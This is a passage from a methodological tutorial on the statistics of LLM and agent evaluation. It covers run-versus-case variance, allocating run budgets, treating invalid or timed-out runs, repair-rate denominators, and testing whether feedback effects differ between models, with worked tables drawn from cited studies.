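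Whether run noise is enough depends on which of NIST's two quantities a claim is about. Benchmark accuracy concerns only the cases in the test, so the error is √(V_r/(nK)) for a score or √(D_r/(nK)) for a difference. Enough repeats can make this error arbitrarily small. Benchmark accuracy is the relevant quantity in Wang's examples, a driving test whose questions are published in advance and a list of important unsolved problems. The same applies to a team that wants to know which message works better on its own 50 recurring jobs.

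Most papers make claims about generalized accuracy, such as that test reports help models repair code. The uncertainty in such a claim includes the variation between cases, which repeated runs cannot remove. Wang criticises benchmark papers whose intervals reflect only the variation between runs, because readers will take those intervals as evidence about general ability.

Researchers rarely draw their cases at random, so "cases like these" has no precise meaning. Zhou and colleagues concede this about their own problems, which were the 99 most recent ones they could use. The interval over cases is therefore an idealisation, but that doesn't justify using the narrower interval over runs to support a general claim. An unrepresentative set adds an error that neither interval includes.

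In the flight study, agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the programs were scored on other flights from that year. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code, and the advantage of a larger model over a smaller one fell from 0.87 to 0.44 between-run standard deviations. One agent had clearly gained more than the others from the larger model on the 2006 flights, but on the 2007 flights that difference could not be distinguished from noise. Fifty-two runs were enough to measure the 2006 result precisely, but they could not show how it would change with new data.

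Repeated runs on the same cases can also make a trivial difference significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true/false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. Enough runs would establish that the difference is real, but it would still be one point, and a majority vote over many answers would bring both models to 100%.

A results table can avoid the ambiguity by giving the counts and both kinds of spread. For the example at the start, the entry could be: "70% (30 cases × 5 runs); 95% interval over cases 55% to 85%; standard deviation between runs 4.2 points." A comparison of two conditions should include the same information for the difference, with the repeats averaged within each case first.

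### How to spend a fixed budget of runs

Take 50 cases with a success rate of 80%. Wang's rule gives D_c + D_r = 0.16. Suppose the case noise is half as large as the run noise, measured as standard errors, so that D_c = 0.032 and D_r = 0.128. The standard errors of the difference, in points, are then:

| Runs per case and condition | These 50 cases only | Cases like them | Same number of runs, all on new cases |
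|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

For a general claim, new cases always reduce the error more than repeats if both cost the same. Running five times as many cases once each gives an error of 2.5 points, which is as low as unlimited repeats of the original 50 could bring it. Still, running the original 50 three times each cuts the error by almost a third.

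New cases usually cost more than repeats, since someone has to write and check them. If a new case costs c, and one more run under each condition costs r, the best number of runs per case is

K = √((D_r/D_c) × (c/r)).

With the split assumed above, the best K is 2 × √(c/r). If a case costs as much as four pairs of runs, four runs per case are best. If cases are free, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one run each. For a single model's score, Zhou and colleagues' data give 0.53 × √(c/r), with r now the cost of one run, so repeats are worthwhile only when a case costs more than about 3.5 runs. They also found that the exact choice matters little. When cases were ten times as expensive as assumed, using five runs instead of the optimal 16 widened the interval by only 1.3%.

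Routinely repeating every case can waste most of a budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analysed a multiple-choice benchmark where differences between questions made up 80% of the variance. Running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and new prompt wordings later.

Adaptive methods choose which cases to repeat. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a few pilot runs to decide where further runs will reduce the noise most. With budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, this cut the variance by 13% to 34% on average compared with running every task equally often, which narrows an error bar by 7% to 19%. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a budget between new tasks and repeats, and narrows the interval when repeated runs agree. On a set of programming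 problems with 1,100 outputs per model, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 31%. Small studies can get most of the benefit by running a pilot with two or three repeats, estimating D_c and D_r, and then deciding how many repeats to use.

For the Java repairs, repeated runs are easier to add than new cases because the supply of checked programs is limited and attempts are cheap. Ten runs of all 50 programs under all three kinds of feedback would take 1,500 repair attempts and cost about 30 Canadian cents. Each run should also use a newly generated "human" comment for each program, since otherwise the same unusually good or bad comment would affect every run.

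## Which cases count as valid?

Researchers often decide which attempts to include in the denominator of a success rate after the runs are over. If a server crashed during some attempts or the model ran out of time on others, they have to either count those attempts as failures or exclude them. This choice can change which condition looks better.

Suppose a model tries the same 40 cases under conditions A and B. Under A, 30 attempts end with a valid score, and 24 of them succeed. Under B, 36 end with a valid score, and 27 succeed. On valid cases, A leads by 80% to 75%. If invalid attempts count as failures, B leads by 67.5% to 60%, because A has ten invalid attempts and B only four. If condition A sends the model long test reports and the ten invalid attempts ran out of time, the model failed those cases and 60% is the right figure. If they were instead caused by a server outage that happened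 to occur while A was running, 80% is probably closer.

### What the condition can cause and what it can't

Excluding a case doesn't bias a comparison if the case would have dropped out under either condition, but it can if the condition affects which cases drop out.

| Why a case has no ordinary score | Can the condition cause it? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself is broken | No | Remove it from every condition |
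| The test system fails before the attempt starts | No | Run it again |
| An outage interrupts the attempt | Partly, since longer attempts are more exposed | Run it again under a fixed rule |
| The model hits a limit on time, memory or length | Yes | Grade what it left behind |
| Nobody can read the answer | Yes | Count a failure |
| The model refuses | Yes | Count a failure, and report refusals separately |
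| The model solved the case at its first attempt | Not if the conditions share that attempt, but it varies between models | Keep the case in the total |

Lalonde and colleagues dealt with broken tasks in the right order, checking their Java tasks before they tried any kind of feedback.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) had two models write mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Thirty of the problems turned out to be broken. They use a notation for sums that the current version of Lean's library can't read, so all 6,360 attempts on them failed, whatever the feedback. Cases that every attempt fails don't affect a paired test, but they shrink the difference in percentage points. The model Qwen3.6-27B solved 45 of 167 problems when told only to produce a correct proof, and 40 when it also saw a failed proof and the error message. Dropping the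 thirty broken problems widens that gap from 3.0 to 3.6 percentage points.

Technical faults are harder to classify and can easily be counted as results. *MANGO Arena* (2026) tests language models by having them run companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek failed, as did 8 calls to a model called Luna. The simulation treated each failed call as an order of zero and logged a rule violation. Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests per minute and disappeared once the test software stayed within it. In the second round, DeepSeek still failed seven times because it spent its entire output allowance on hidden reasoning before writing an answer. Only these second-round failures reflect a model's behaviour, but the original log would have counted failures against both models.

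A rule that excludes cases with technical faults has to apply to successes as well as failures. Researchers tend to look for faults among the failures, and if they drop those cases but keep successes with the same fault, they inflate the success rate. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes an outage of the service that lets simulated robots see. The agent correctly answered that its vision was down, but the grader marked a failure. Since then, any episode with such a connection error counts as inconclusive, whatever its outcome.

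*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up software, reports what happened to all its runs. Eight agents did 32 tasks three times each, for a total of 768 scored runs. Another 349 runs got no score because of failed connections, cancellations and similar faults, and the benchmark's operators continued or replaced them. Running out of time or memory counts against the agent. The benchmark selects the three runs for each agent and task by finish time and status, never by score.

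*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, doesn't score an attempt if a fault occurs before the agent can start work, and runs a new one instead. After that point every attempt counts, even if the agent damages its own test environment. Otherwise an agent could get a second try by breaking the machine.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. It excludes about 27% of trials as infrastructure failures but keeps those that ran out of time and grades whatever the agent left behind. Of the timed-out trials, 11.8% pass, so marking them all as failures would be slightly unfair. Dropping them would be much worse because it would most raise the scores of the weakest agents, which run out of time more often than they finish with a wrong answer.

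Refusals and unreadable answers are also model behavior. In *JudgeSense*, which varies the wording of instructions to AI graders, one grader declined a quarter of the items on relevance, while another declined none with the same prompts. A new wording can change whether a grader answers an item. When it does, scoring only the answered items compares the wordings on different sets of items, selected partly by the wordings themselves.

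Some papers exclude unreadable answers and check whether that matters. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which also tests AI graders, permanently dropped verdicts that were still missing after two retries. It argues that these were spread evenly over levels of difficulty, which helps but doesn't show that every grader lost the same share. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) more usefully reports that fewer than 3% of each grader's outputs lacked a readable score, and that the rate of each type of failure differed by no more than one percentage point between ordinary and altered inputs. Excluding so few outputs, at such similar rates, can hardly reverse a large difference.

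### Cases the model solved at the first attempt

Many studies give feedback only on cases that the model failed at first, because feedback needs a mistake to respond to. This is a reasonable way to compare two messages sent to one model if both conditions start from the same first attempt, because the failure then happened before the model saw either message. *Seq@K* reports the share of failed criteria that a model repaired, but each condition has its own first attempt, so the number of criteria to repair differs between conditions.

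Comparing models by repair rate, the share of first-attempt failures that a model fixes with feedback, is much less safe. In an invented set of 50 cases, 20 are easy, 20 medium and 10 hard. A weak model solves only the easy cases at its first attempt, then repairs 15 medium cases and one hard one, or 53% of its 30 failures. A strong model solves all the easy and medium cases at its first attempt, then repairs three of the ten hard ones, or 30%. The strong model has the lower repair rate, although it repaired three times as many hard cases and finished with 43 successes to the weak model's 36. The two rates can't be ranked against each other because the strong model's covers only hard cases, while the weak model's covers mostly medium ones.

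Li and Li's proofs show the same effect with real models. Their 167 problems were ones Qwen had found hard in an earlier screening. They also needed a failed proof of each problem from the second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, so for that model they dropped 30 problems it had solved on every try (not the thirty unreadable ones). When told only to produce a correct proof, Qwen solved 45 of 167 problems (27%) and DeepSeek-Prover solved 34 of 137 (25%). Crediting DeepSeek-Prover with the 30 it always solved would raise its score to 64 of 167 (38%), but that comparison would be unfair to Qwen because the problems were chosen for being hard for Qwen. Li and Li sensibly don't rank the two models.

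In Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, two small models, Ornith and Gemma, attempted 72 programming tasks. A set of public tests checked each first answer, and the model got a second try only if the answer failed them. For one kind of second try, a fresh attempt at the original task, the counts support three different comparisons:

| Denominator | Ornith | Gemma |
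|---|---|---|
| Tasks that got a second try | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Tasks with a wrong first answer | 6 of 35 (17%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| All tasks, counting first-try successes | 43 of 72 (60%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |

Ornith looks clearly better in the first row, about equal in the second and slightly worse in the third. The public tests caused most of the change. Seventeen of Ornith's wrong first answers and nine of Gemma's passed these tests, so those tasks never got a second try and were left out of the first row. Rykhtik uses all 72 tasks for the main comparison, and only that row shows how many tasks would end up solved for a user.

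Selecting failures also selects bad luck. If a model solves case i with probability pᵢ, it fails once and then succeeds on an independent retry with probability (1 − pᵢ) × pᵢ. The share of first-time failures that a plain retry would fix is therefore

average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / average of (1 − pᵢ) = V_r / (1 − m),

where V_r is the variance between runs of the same case and m the success rate. In the invented example of 30 cases run five times, V_r was 0.053 and m was 0.7, so a retry with no feedback would repair about 18% of the failures.

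*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar figure from 1,068 questions that a model had failed. A plain retry solved 15.1% of them, and a retry with a diagnosis of the error solved 18.5%. The diagnosis therefore added 3.4 points, and attributing the full 18.5% to it would overstate its effect more than five times. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes an AI support assistant for users of a supercomputing centre, explains that if researchers choose cases because they failed, the failure rate before the fix is 100% by construction. The fix has to be compared with doing nothing, so plain retries are the natural baseline.

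### Three ways to handle the gaps

Once researchers have rerun the purely technical faults, some results may still be missing. They can count every assigned case, keep only cases valid under both conditions, or work out how far the missing results could move the answer. For the 40 cases in the opening example, the three remedies give these figures beside the original comparison:

| Analysis | A | B | B minus A (points) |
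|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition's valid cases | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| All 40 cases, missing results as failures | 60% | 67.5% | +7.5 |
| The 30 cases valid under both | 80% | 70% to 90% | −10 to +10 |
| Worst and best case, all 40 | 60% to 85% | 67.5% to 77.5% | −17.5 to +17.5 |

Counting every assigned case, with missing results as failures, estimates how often the whole set-up delivers a working result. Users care about this rate, and keeping every case preserves the pairing. However, the rate underestimates the model's ability if the missing results were the researchers' fault. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, counts cases this way when it compares different agent programs. In its additional experiments, only 11 of 2,073 planned runs lacked a score, so the way they were counted could make little difference there.

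Keeping only the cases valid under both conditions estimates the difference on those cases, which may well be easier than the rest. The third row of the table assumes that B's four invalid cases are among A's ten. B then has six more valid cases than A, and its rate on the 30 shared cases depends on how many of those six it solved. B has 21 successes on the shared cases if it solved all six, which puts it below A, and 27 if it solved none, which puts it above A.

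The shared set also shrinks as conditions are added. If each of six conditions independently loses 5% of cases, 26% of cases are missing from at least one. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which tests whether a second model's review improves a program, kept only the 116 tasks with a valid result under all six of its conditions. It excluded a task if any condition ran out of time or budget, among other reasons. Writing and then reviewing a program takes longer than only writing it, so this rule may hide some failures caused by adding a review.

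*Worst-case and best-case bounds* give the range of differences that the missing results allow, rather than a single estimate. The worst case for B counts B's missing results as failures and A's as passes, and the best case does the reverse. In the example, B minus A ranges from 27 − 34 = −7 cases to 31 − 24 = +7. The width of this range is the total number of missing results under both conditions divided by the number of cases, here 14/40, or 35 percentage points. The bounds are not a confidence interval, because they leave out the chance variation in the results that did arrive.

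Sorting the missing results by cause can narrow the bounds a great deal. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, counts a run that exhausts its budget as a failure and keeps bounds for runs that still can't be scored after a rerun. Suppose that eight of A's ten missing results were timeouts and two were crashes, while B had one timeout and three crashes. Counting the timeouts as failures leaves A with 24 to 26 successes and B with 27 to 30. B then leads by 2.5 to 15 points, so which model is ahead no longer depends on the missing results. A paper could print A's result as "24 of 40 (8 timeouts counted as failures, 2 crashes unscored)" so that readers can recalculate it under another rule.

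### AgentFaultBench: advice that only some agents receive

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether advice helps an AI agent recover when one of its tools fails. The agents had to file a report and open an issue in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, while the test software injected faults such as a temporary refusal to accept requests. When an agent tried to finish with steps undone, the "guided" policy sent it a list of those steps, while the "neutral" policy only offered one more turn. The main experiment had 1,944 planned runs, including those that used an older form of advice. Of these, 61 were interrupted and four had ambiguous results, so 65 outcomes are unknown.

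Each model has 216 planned pairs of a guided and a neutral run. Gupta computes the difference from pairs with two known outcomes and puts bounds over all 216 beside it:

| Model | Pairs with both outcomes known | Guided won | Neutral won | Guided minus neutral (points) | Bounds over all 216 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 216 | 2 | 20 | −8.3 | −8.3 to −8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 | 8 | 8 | 0.0 | −3.2 to +1.4 |
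| GPT-4.1 | 188 | 3 | 1 | +1.1 | −4.6 to +11.1 |

For GPT-4.1, the size of the effect depends on which runs are counted. Guided agents succeeded in 73 of 198 known runs and neutral ones in 67 of 200, a gap of 3.4 points. The gap is 1.1 points among the known pairs and 2.8 points if all missing results count as failures. The bounds include zero, so Gupta calls the comparison inconclusive.

The advice did hurt GPT-4o mini in this experiment. In all 20 pairs that the neutral policy won, the guided agent received its message, used no further tool and reported that the task was incomplete. The 20–2 split is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nine tasks are closely related. The p-value is 0.016 with each task as one unit (0.047 after Holm's correction) and 0.25 with each of the three task families as one unit. Gupta also chose this experiment as the main one after seeing the results of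 other experiments.

Only about half of the runs under either policy triggered a message, so it is tempting to analyse just those runs. For GPT-4o mini, the pairs divide as follows:

| Who received a message | Pairs | Guided won | Neutral won | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Only the guided agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | −50.0 |
| Only the neutral agent | 11 | 1 | 0 | +9.1 |
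| Both agents | 104 | 1 | 15 | −13.5 |

In the rows with one message, the two runs had diverged before the wording could have any effect. An agent that completes every step never triggers a message, so receiving one is a sign that the run is already in trouble. Across the three models, 23 such pairs had different outcomes, and all 23 favoured the agent that received nothing, but this doesn't show that messages do harm.

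Gupta also refuses to interpret the 104 pairs with two messages causally, because the agents' behaviour after assignment determined which pairs qualified. This may be stricter than necessary. Both policies used the same trigger, so if they treated the agents identically up to that point, the selection shouldn't favour either one. The comparison over all assigned pairs is still the better main result because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

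A separate experiment with DeepSeek and Qwen models lost many more runs. DeepSeek's bounds are −25.0 and +20.4 points over 108 pairs. Fifteen of its unknown results come from runs that hit a limit on calls or input, which *AGIBenchmark* would probably count as failures. Counting them that way would narrow the gap between the bounds from 45 points to 31.

For Qwen, only 39 of 108 pairs have two known outcomes. The guided policy won five of these and lost none, a lead of 12.8 points with a bootstrap interval from 2.9 to 23.7. Depending on the unknown outcomes, the lead over all 108 pairs could be anywhere from −43.5 to +47.2 points. Gupta then checked the saved records of 205 of the 206 runs that had started and found that no agent in them had received the late advice.

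## What follows when the effect differs between models?

Suppose models A and B each try the same 50 cases twice, once with only the message "the code is wrong" and once with a full test report. Model A solves six cases only with the report and none only with the bare message, a 6–0 split with p = 0.031. Model B's split is 4–0, with p = 0.125. A gained 12 points and B gained 8, and every discordant case in both models favours the report, yet many papers would conclude that the report helps A but not B.

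If the report helps A more than B, that is an *interaction*, a difference between models in how much a condition helps them. The test for it subtracts B's gain on each case (+1, 0 or −1) from A's. If the six cases and the four are ten different cases, six differences favour A and four favour B, and a 6–4 split has p = 0.75. If B's four cases are among A's six, the differences on those four are zero, which leaves a 2–0 split with p = 0.5. Either way, there is no evidence that the models differ in how much the report helps them. With ten different cases, the 95% interval for the 4-point gap runs from about −8 to +16.

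The interaction test is hard to pass with so few cases. If A's split is 6–0 and B has no discordant cases, the interaction has p = 0.031, but one gain for B on any case raises p above 0.05. Detecting an interaction generally takes more data than detecting an effect. If two models' gains are independent and have equal variance, the difference between them has a standard error √2 times as large as either one's, so detecting a difference half the size of the effect takes (2√2)² = 8 times as many cases as detecting the effect.

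Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, stress that their point goes beyond the arbitrariness of the 0.05 line. Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an extreme case. Results with p = 0.005 and p = 0.2 lie 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its standard error (p = 0.28).

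The mistake is common in other sciences. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that only 29% of the relevant analyses tested whether a treatment affected the sexes differently. Most of the others compared whether the effect was significant in each sex. An earlier review of 520 neuroscience articles had found the same error in about half of those whose design made it possible. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect on how much money people handed over in a trust game (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but not in a game of pure risk (p = 0.98). The experimenters concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether its effects in the two games differed.

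Sorting language models by whether each shows a significant effect causes the same problem. The paper introducing the GSM-Symbolic benchmark reported that 25 models did worse when 100 school mathematics questions were rewritten with new names and numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) analysed 20 of these models one at a time and found a significant change in only eight. That is a fair objection to claims about each model, but it doesn't show that the other twelve were unaffected. If all 20 had lost the same amount and each test had 40% power, about eight would have reached significance.

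### Four models on the same 18 tasks

Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, tested the interaction directly. Four OpenAI models handled 18 customer-service tasks, three times each per condition. In one condition, a single simulated colleague held all the records and tools. In the other, these were split among six colleagues, and the model had to find out who could do what. With six colleagues, success fell by 63 points for gpt-5.2 and 30 for gpt-5.4, and both intervals excluded zero. It fell by 11 points for both gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol, but those intervals included zero.

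Hsu and Lu averaged the three runs of each task, computed each model's loss, and subtracted one model's loss from another's. They then flipped the signs of the 18 task differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average difference was at least as large as the observed one.

| Pair | Extra loss of the first model (points) | 95% interval | Exact p | After Holm's correction |
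|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 vs gpt-5.4 | 33 | 13 to 54 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| gpt-5.2 vs gpt-5.5 | 52 | 28 to 76 | 0.0006 | 0.004 |
| gpt-5.2 vs gpt-5.6-sol | 52 | 25 to 79 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| gpt-5.4 vs gpt-5.5 | 19 | −4 to 41 | 0.135 | 0.41 |
| gpt-5.4 vs gpt-5.6-sol | 19 | −6 to 43 | 0.169 | 0.41 |
| gpt-5.5 vs gpt-5.6-sol | 0 | −27 to 27 | 1 | 1 |

Direct tests between the models show that gpt-5.2 loses more performance than each of the other three, but they don't detect differences among those three. The separate intervals instead suggest that gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4 lose performance and the two newer models don't. Hsu and Lu added the direct tests after seeing the results and call them exploratory.

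They justify the sign flips by treating the two conditions as interchangeable within a task, which is an odd assumption because all four models did worse under one condition. Swapping the two models' losses within a task gives the same arithmetic and fits the question better, since the hypothesis is that both models lose equally.

Four models make six pairs and ten make 45, so one overall test is often a better start than testing every pair. Hsu and Lu measured the spread of the four models' scores on each task and found that it was larger under the second condition (p = 0.013).

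The number of tasks limits an interaction test just as it limits any other. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether the later stages of training change how a model reacts to a prompt that looks like a test. The comparison used 1,680 trials but only 20 distinct items. For refusals, the interaction had p = 0.050 by the usual formula and 0.062 when the analysis resampled whole items.

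### Adding up models that share their cases

Sometimes researchers want one answer for all the models together. Adding up the discordant cases across models is flawed because it treats five models tested on the same 50 cases as 250 independent cases.

A permutation test avoids this mistake. It swaps the two conditions for a whole case at once, in every model, and so keeps together whatever the models share, such as a report that gives away the solution to one program. Take three models and 50 cases, of which only these four had different outcomes under the two conditions (+1 means that the model solved the case only with the report, −1 only with the bare message):

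| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Adding up the entries gives 8–1 in favour of the report, with p = 0.039, but the nine discordant results came from only four cases. Swapping the conditions for a whole case flips the sign of its sum, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. The observed total is 7, and only the pattern with all four sums positive gives more, at 9. Counting the observed pattern, two are at least this favourable to the report and two are equally extreme in the other direction, so p = 4/16 = 0.25. With four cases, this test can't produce a p-value below 0.125.

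If the same nine results had come from nine different cases, the permutation test would also give 0.039. Extra models add evidence when their results come from different cases. For example, if five models each favour the report 2–0, each model alone gives p = 0.5, but if the ten cases are all different, the combined split is 10–0 and p = 0.002.

The same method handles related cases. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software environments, has 14 families of tasks that share files. Its analysis flips whole families, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns, few enough to check them all. Gemini-3.6-Flash beat Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite (p = 0.0015), and comparing Gemini-3.6-Flash with Claude-Sonnet-5 gave p = 0.59. *IBBench-Light* (2026) has 12 variants of each of 12 basic tasks. It likewise treats each basic task as one unit, and reports how its results change when it drops one basic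 task at a time.

A combined result is an average, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. *DEPART* found this with tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces before a language model reads it. Different tokenizers penalise different languages, so a single estimate for all seven models was close to zero.

A useful check on an average across models is to recompute it with each model left out in turn. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, changed agents' tools and pooled the results of three models. Letting agents resume an interrupted job raised recovery by 100 points, and this held whichever model Wang left out. Letting agents verify their work cut false reports about the outcome by 27.8 points on average, but the benefit depended strongly on the model.

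### A hint that helped one model and not another

In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search synthetic patient charts and judge whether the records supported a claim. Many questions concerned a completed visit, which these records mark as "finished". They compared ordinary wording with wording that explained this label.

On 24 new patients with 16 tasks each, the hint raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 35.2% to 48.3%, a gain of 13.15 points (95% interval 8.59 to 17.32). Qwen3.8-27B went from 8.9% to 10.3%, a gain of 1.43 points (−1.30 to 4.17). A reader who concluded from these figures alone that the effects differ could be making the mistake Gelman and Stern describe. But Cuturrufo and colleagues also computed the difference between the gains, which was 11.72 points (6.90 to 16.15). They calculated the interval by resampling whole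 patients, keeping both models' results for each patient together. Such intervals tend to be too narrow with only 24 patients, but even one 50% wider would exclude zero.

A plausible reason for the difference is that Qwen found the right visit in 99.5% of its attempts without the hint, which left almost no errors for a hint about finding visits to correct.

The gap depends on the scale. Qwen started near zero, where the same improvement in log-odds adds fewer points. The hint multiplied Luna's odds of success by about 1.7, and the same factor would have given Qwen a gain of 5.5 points instead of 13. The upper end of Qwen's interval is 4.17 points, so it probably still gained less, but the difference is much less striking than it looks in points. A paper that reports an interaction should state which scale it used.

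In a second experiment, Cuturrufo and colleagues tested four short notes about the records, each on a different group of 32 patients. They published each model's gain over an irrelevant note of the same length. The last column below is a rough calculation from those figures. It treats the two models' errors as independent, although both models read the same charts.

| Subject of the note | Gain for Luna (points) | Gain for GPT-5.6 Terra (points) | Terra minus Luna |
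|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | +12.5 (2 to 23) | +33.6 (26 to 41) | +21 (8 to 35) |
| Diagnoses | +10.9 (2 to 20) | −6.3 (−16 to 3) | −17 (−31 to −4) |
| Vaccinations | +4.7 (−5 to 15) | +10.2 (2 to 19) | +5 (−8 to 19) |
| Test results | −2.3 (−17 to 12) | −8.6 (−20 to 2) | −6 (−24 to 12) |

The notes on diagnoses and vaccinations each have a significant gain for one model but not the other. The models probably differ on the diagnoses note, while the gap on the vaccinations note could easily be chance. The note on visits shows the largest difference between the models, but its effect is significant for both, so comparing only whether each result is significant would have missed that difference.

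### Fourteen settings and no steady winner

In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) studied *skills*, written instructions that an agent keeps and reuses. A model repeatedly revised its own skill after reading records of earlier attempts, which were only successes, only failures, or both. Liu and colleagues report that no kind of feedback had a consistent advantage across the 14 usable settings, which came from three models and five benchmarks.

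On the final test sets, mixed feedback beat failures alone in six settings, lost in six and tied in two. The best feedback may depend on the model, but two equally good kinds of feedback would also produce this result. The study contains good evidence on how much noise to expect.

In several settings no revision beat the original skill, so the final test ran that skill again. On 106 mathematics questions, GPT-5.5 answered 52 correctly with the original skill and 43 when it ran the identical skill a second time. DeepSeek V4-Pro went from 11 to 25, a large change for independent chance on each question, so its two runs may have differed in some shared way. On the same questions, mixed feedback led to eight more correct answers than failures alone with Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight fewer with DeepSeek. Since rerunning an identical skill can change scores by this much, a reversal of that size in single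 runs is no evidence of an interaction between feedback type and model.

The skill that GPT-5.5 wrote from failures lowered its score by 6.6 points in a single run on the 106 questions, but raised it by 5 to 7 points in each of three runs on a fixed panel of 100 questions.

On 281 spreadsheet tasks, all three models scored about 30 to 35 points lower with feedback on successes alone than with mixed feedback. With successes alone, GPT-5.5 kept its original skill because none of its revisions beat it. The effect barely depends on the model, but it does depend on the benchmark. On 1,400 search questions, the same comparison gave differences of less than two points in either direction.

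### The models tested, or a sample of models?

Suppose a condition helps four of five models. Researchers disagree about whether this supports a claim about language models in general or only about those five.

The argument for caution comes from a 1973 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells its main example. Two experimenters use different word lists to test whether people do better with nouns than with verbs. Both want to draw conclusions about all nouns and verbs, but each has tested only one list, and another list might give a different answer. *The generalizability crisis* extends the argument to anything a researcher wants to generalise over, such as tasks or research sites. An analysis that ignores this variation can produce far too many false positives.

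By this reasoning, a claim about language models has to include the variation between models, which can make the interval much wider. The estimated gains from the visit hint are 10.6 points for Luna, 44.5 for Terra, 1.4 for Qwen, 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiments used different patients and settings, and Cuturrufo and colleagues don't pool them, but as a rough illustration, the average gain is 11 points, and the interval for the average across a wider population of models runs from −13 to +35. The interval for Luna's gain alone, measured on 225 patients, is only 4.4 points wide.

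However, researchers choose models on purpose, so nobody can say what population five of them represent. A test that only counts how many of five models show the effect also can't reach p < 0.05, so requiring the wider claim would leave most studies with nothing to report.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) first treats its six models as fixed and then as a sample from a larger population, and notes that six models give a very imprecise estimate of the variation between models. The main effect of conversation memory stayed large in the second analysis. However, that analysis lets the models differ only in their baseline level and assumes that memory affects them all equally, so it can't show whether the effect would hold for a seventh model. Showing that would require a separate memory effect for each model, drawn from a common distribution, as in the δⱼ term of the mixed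 model.

Data from a handful of models can support only a narrow claim, such as "in these five models, on cases like these". Readers can judge how closely a sixth model resembles the five, especially if the paper shows each model's result.

### One row per model, then one test

Here are invented results for five models that tried the same 50 cases with a bare message and with a test report:

| Model | Solved only with report | Solved only with bare message | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
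|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | +12 | 2 to 21 |
| B | 4 | 0 | +8 | −0.5 to 16 |
| C | 5 | 3 | +4 | −7 to 15 |
| D | 3 | 2 | +2 | −7 to 11 |
| E | 1 | 4 | −6 | −15 to 3 |
| Average | | | +4 | 0 to 8 |

The table leaves out a column of p-values or stars, because readers would use it to sort the models into those that benefit and those that don't. One test of the interaction goes below the table instead. Cochran's Q, which earlier compared three kinds of feedback, also works here with each model's gain on a case in place of a success:

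Q = (M − 1) × Σ(Gⱼ − Ḡ)² / S,

where M is the number of models, Gⱼ is model j's total gain and Ḡ is the average of those totals. S measures how much the models disagree within each case: take each model's gain minus the average gain on that case, square it, and add up the squares over all models and cases.

The five totals are 6, 4, 2, 1 and −3. Their average is 2, and their squared distances from it add up to 16 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 25 = 46. If the 28 discordant results fall on 28 different cases, each of those cases adds 0.8 to S, so S = 22.4. Then Q = 4 × 46/22.4 = 8.2, and the usual approximation for five models gives p = 0.08. The report seems to help A and hurt E, but the gap between the best and worst of five models is not clearly larger than noise would produce.

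A reader can't check that p-value from the table alone, because S depends on which cases the models share. If several models gained on the same cases, the same five rows would give a different Q. A paper that claims a model-dependent effect should therefore publish one line per case, showing every model's result under both conditions.

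## When does a higher score show that one kind of feedback is better?

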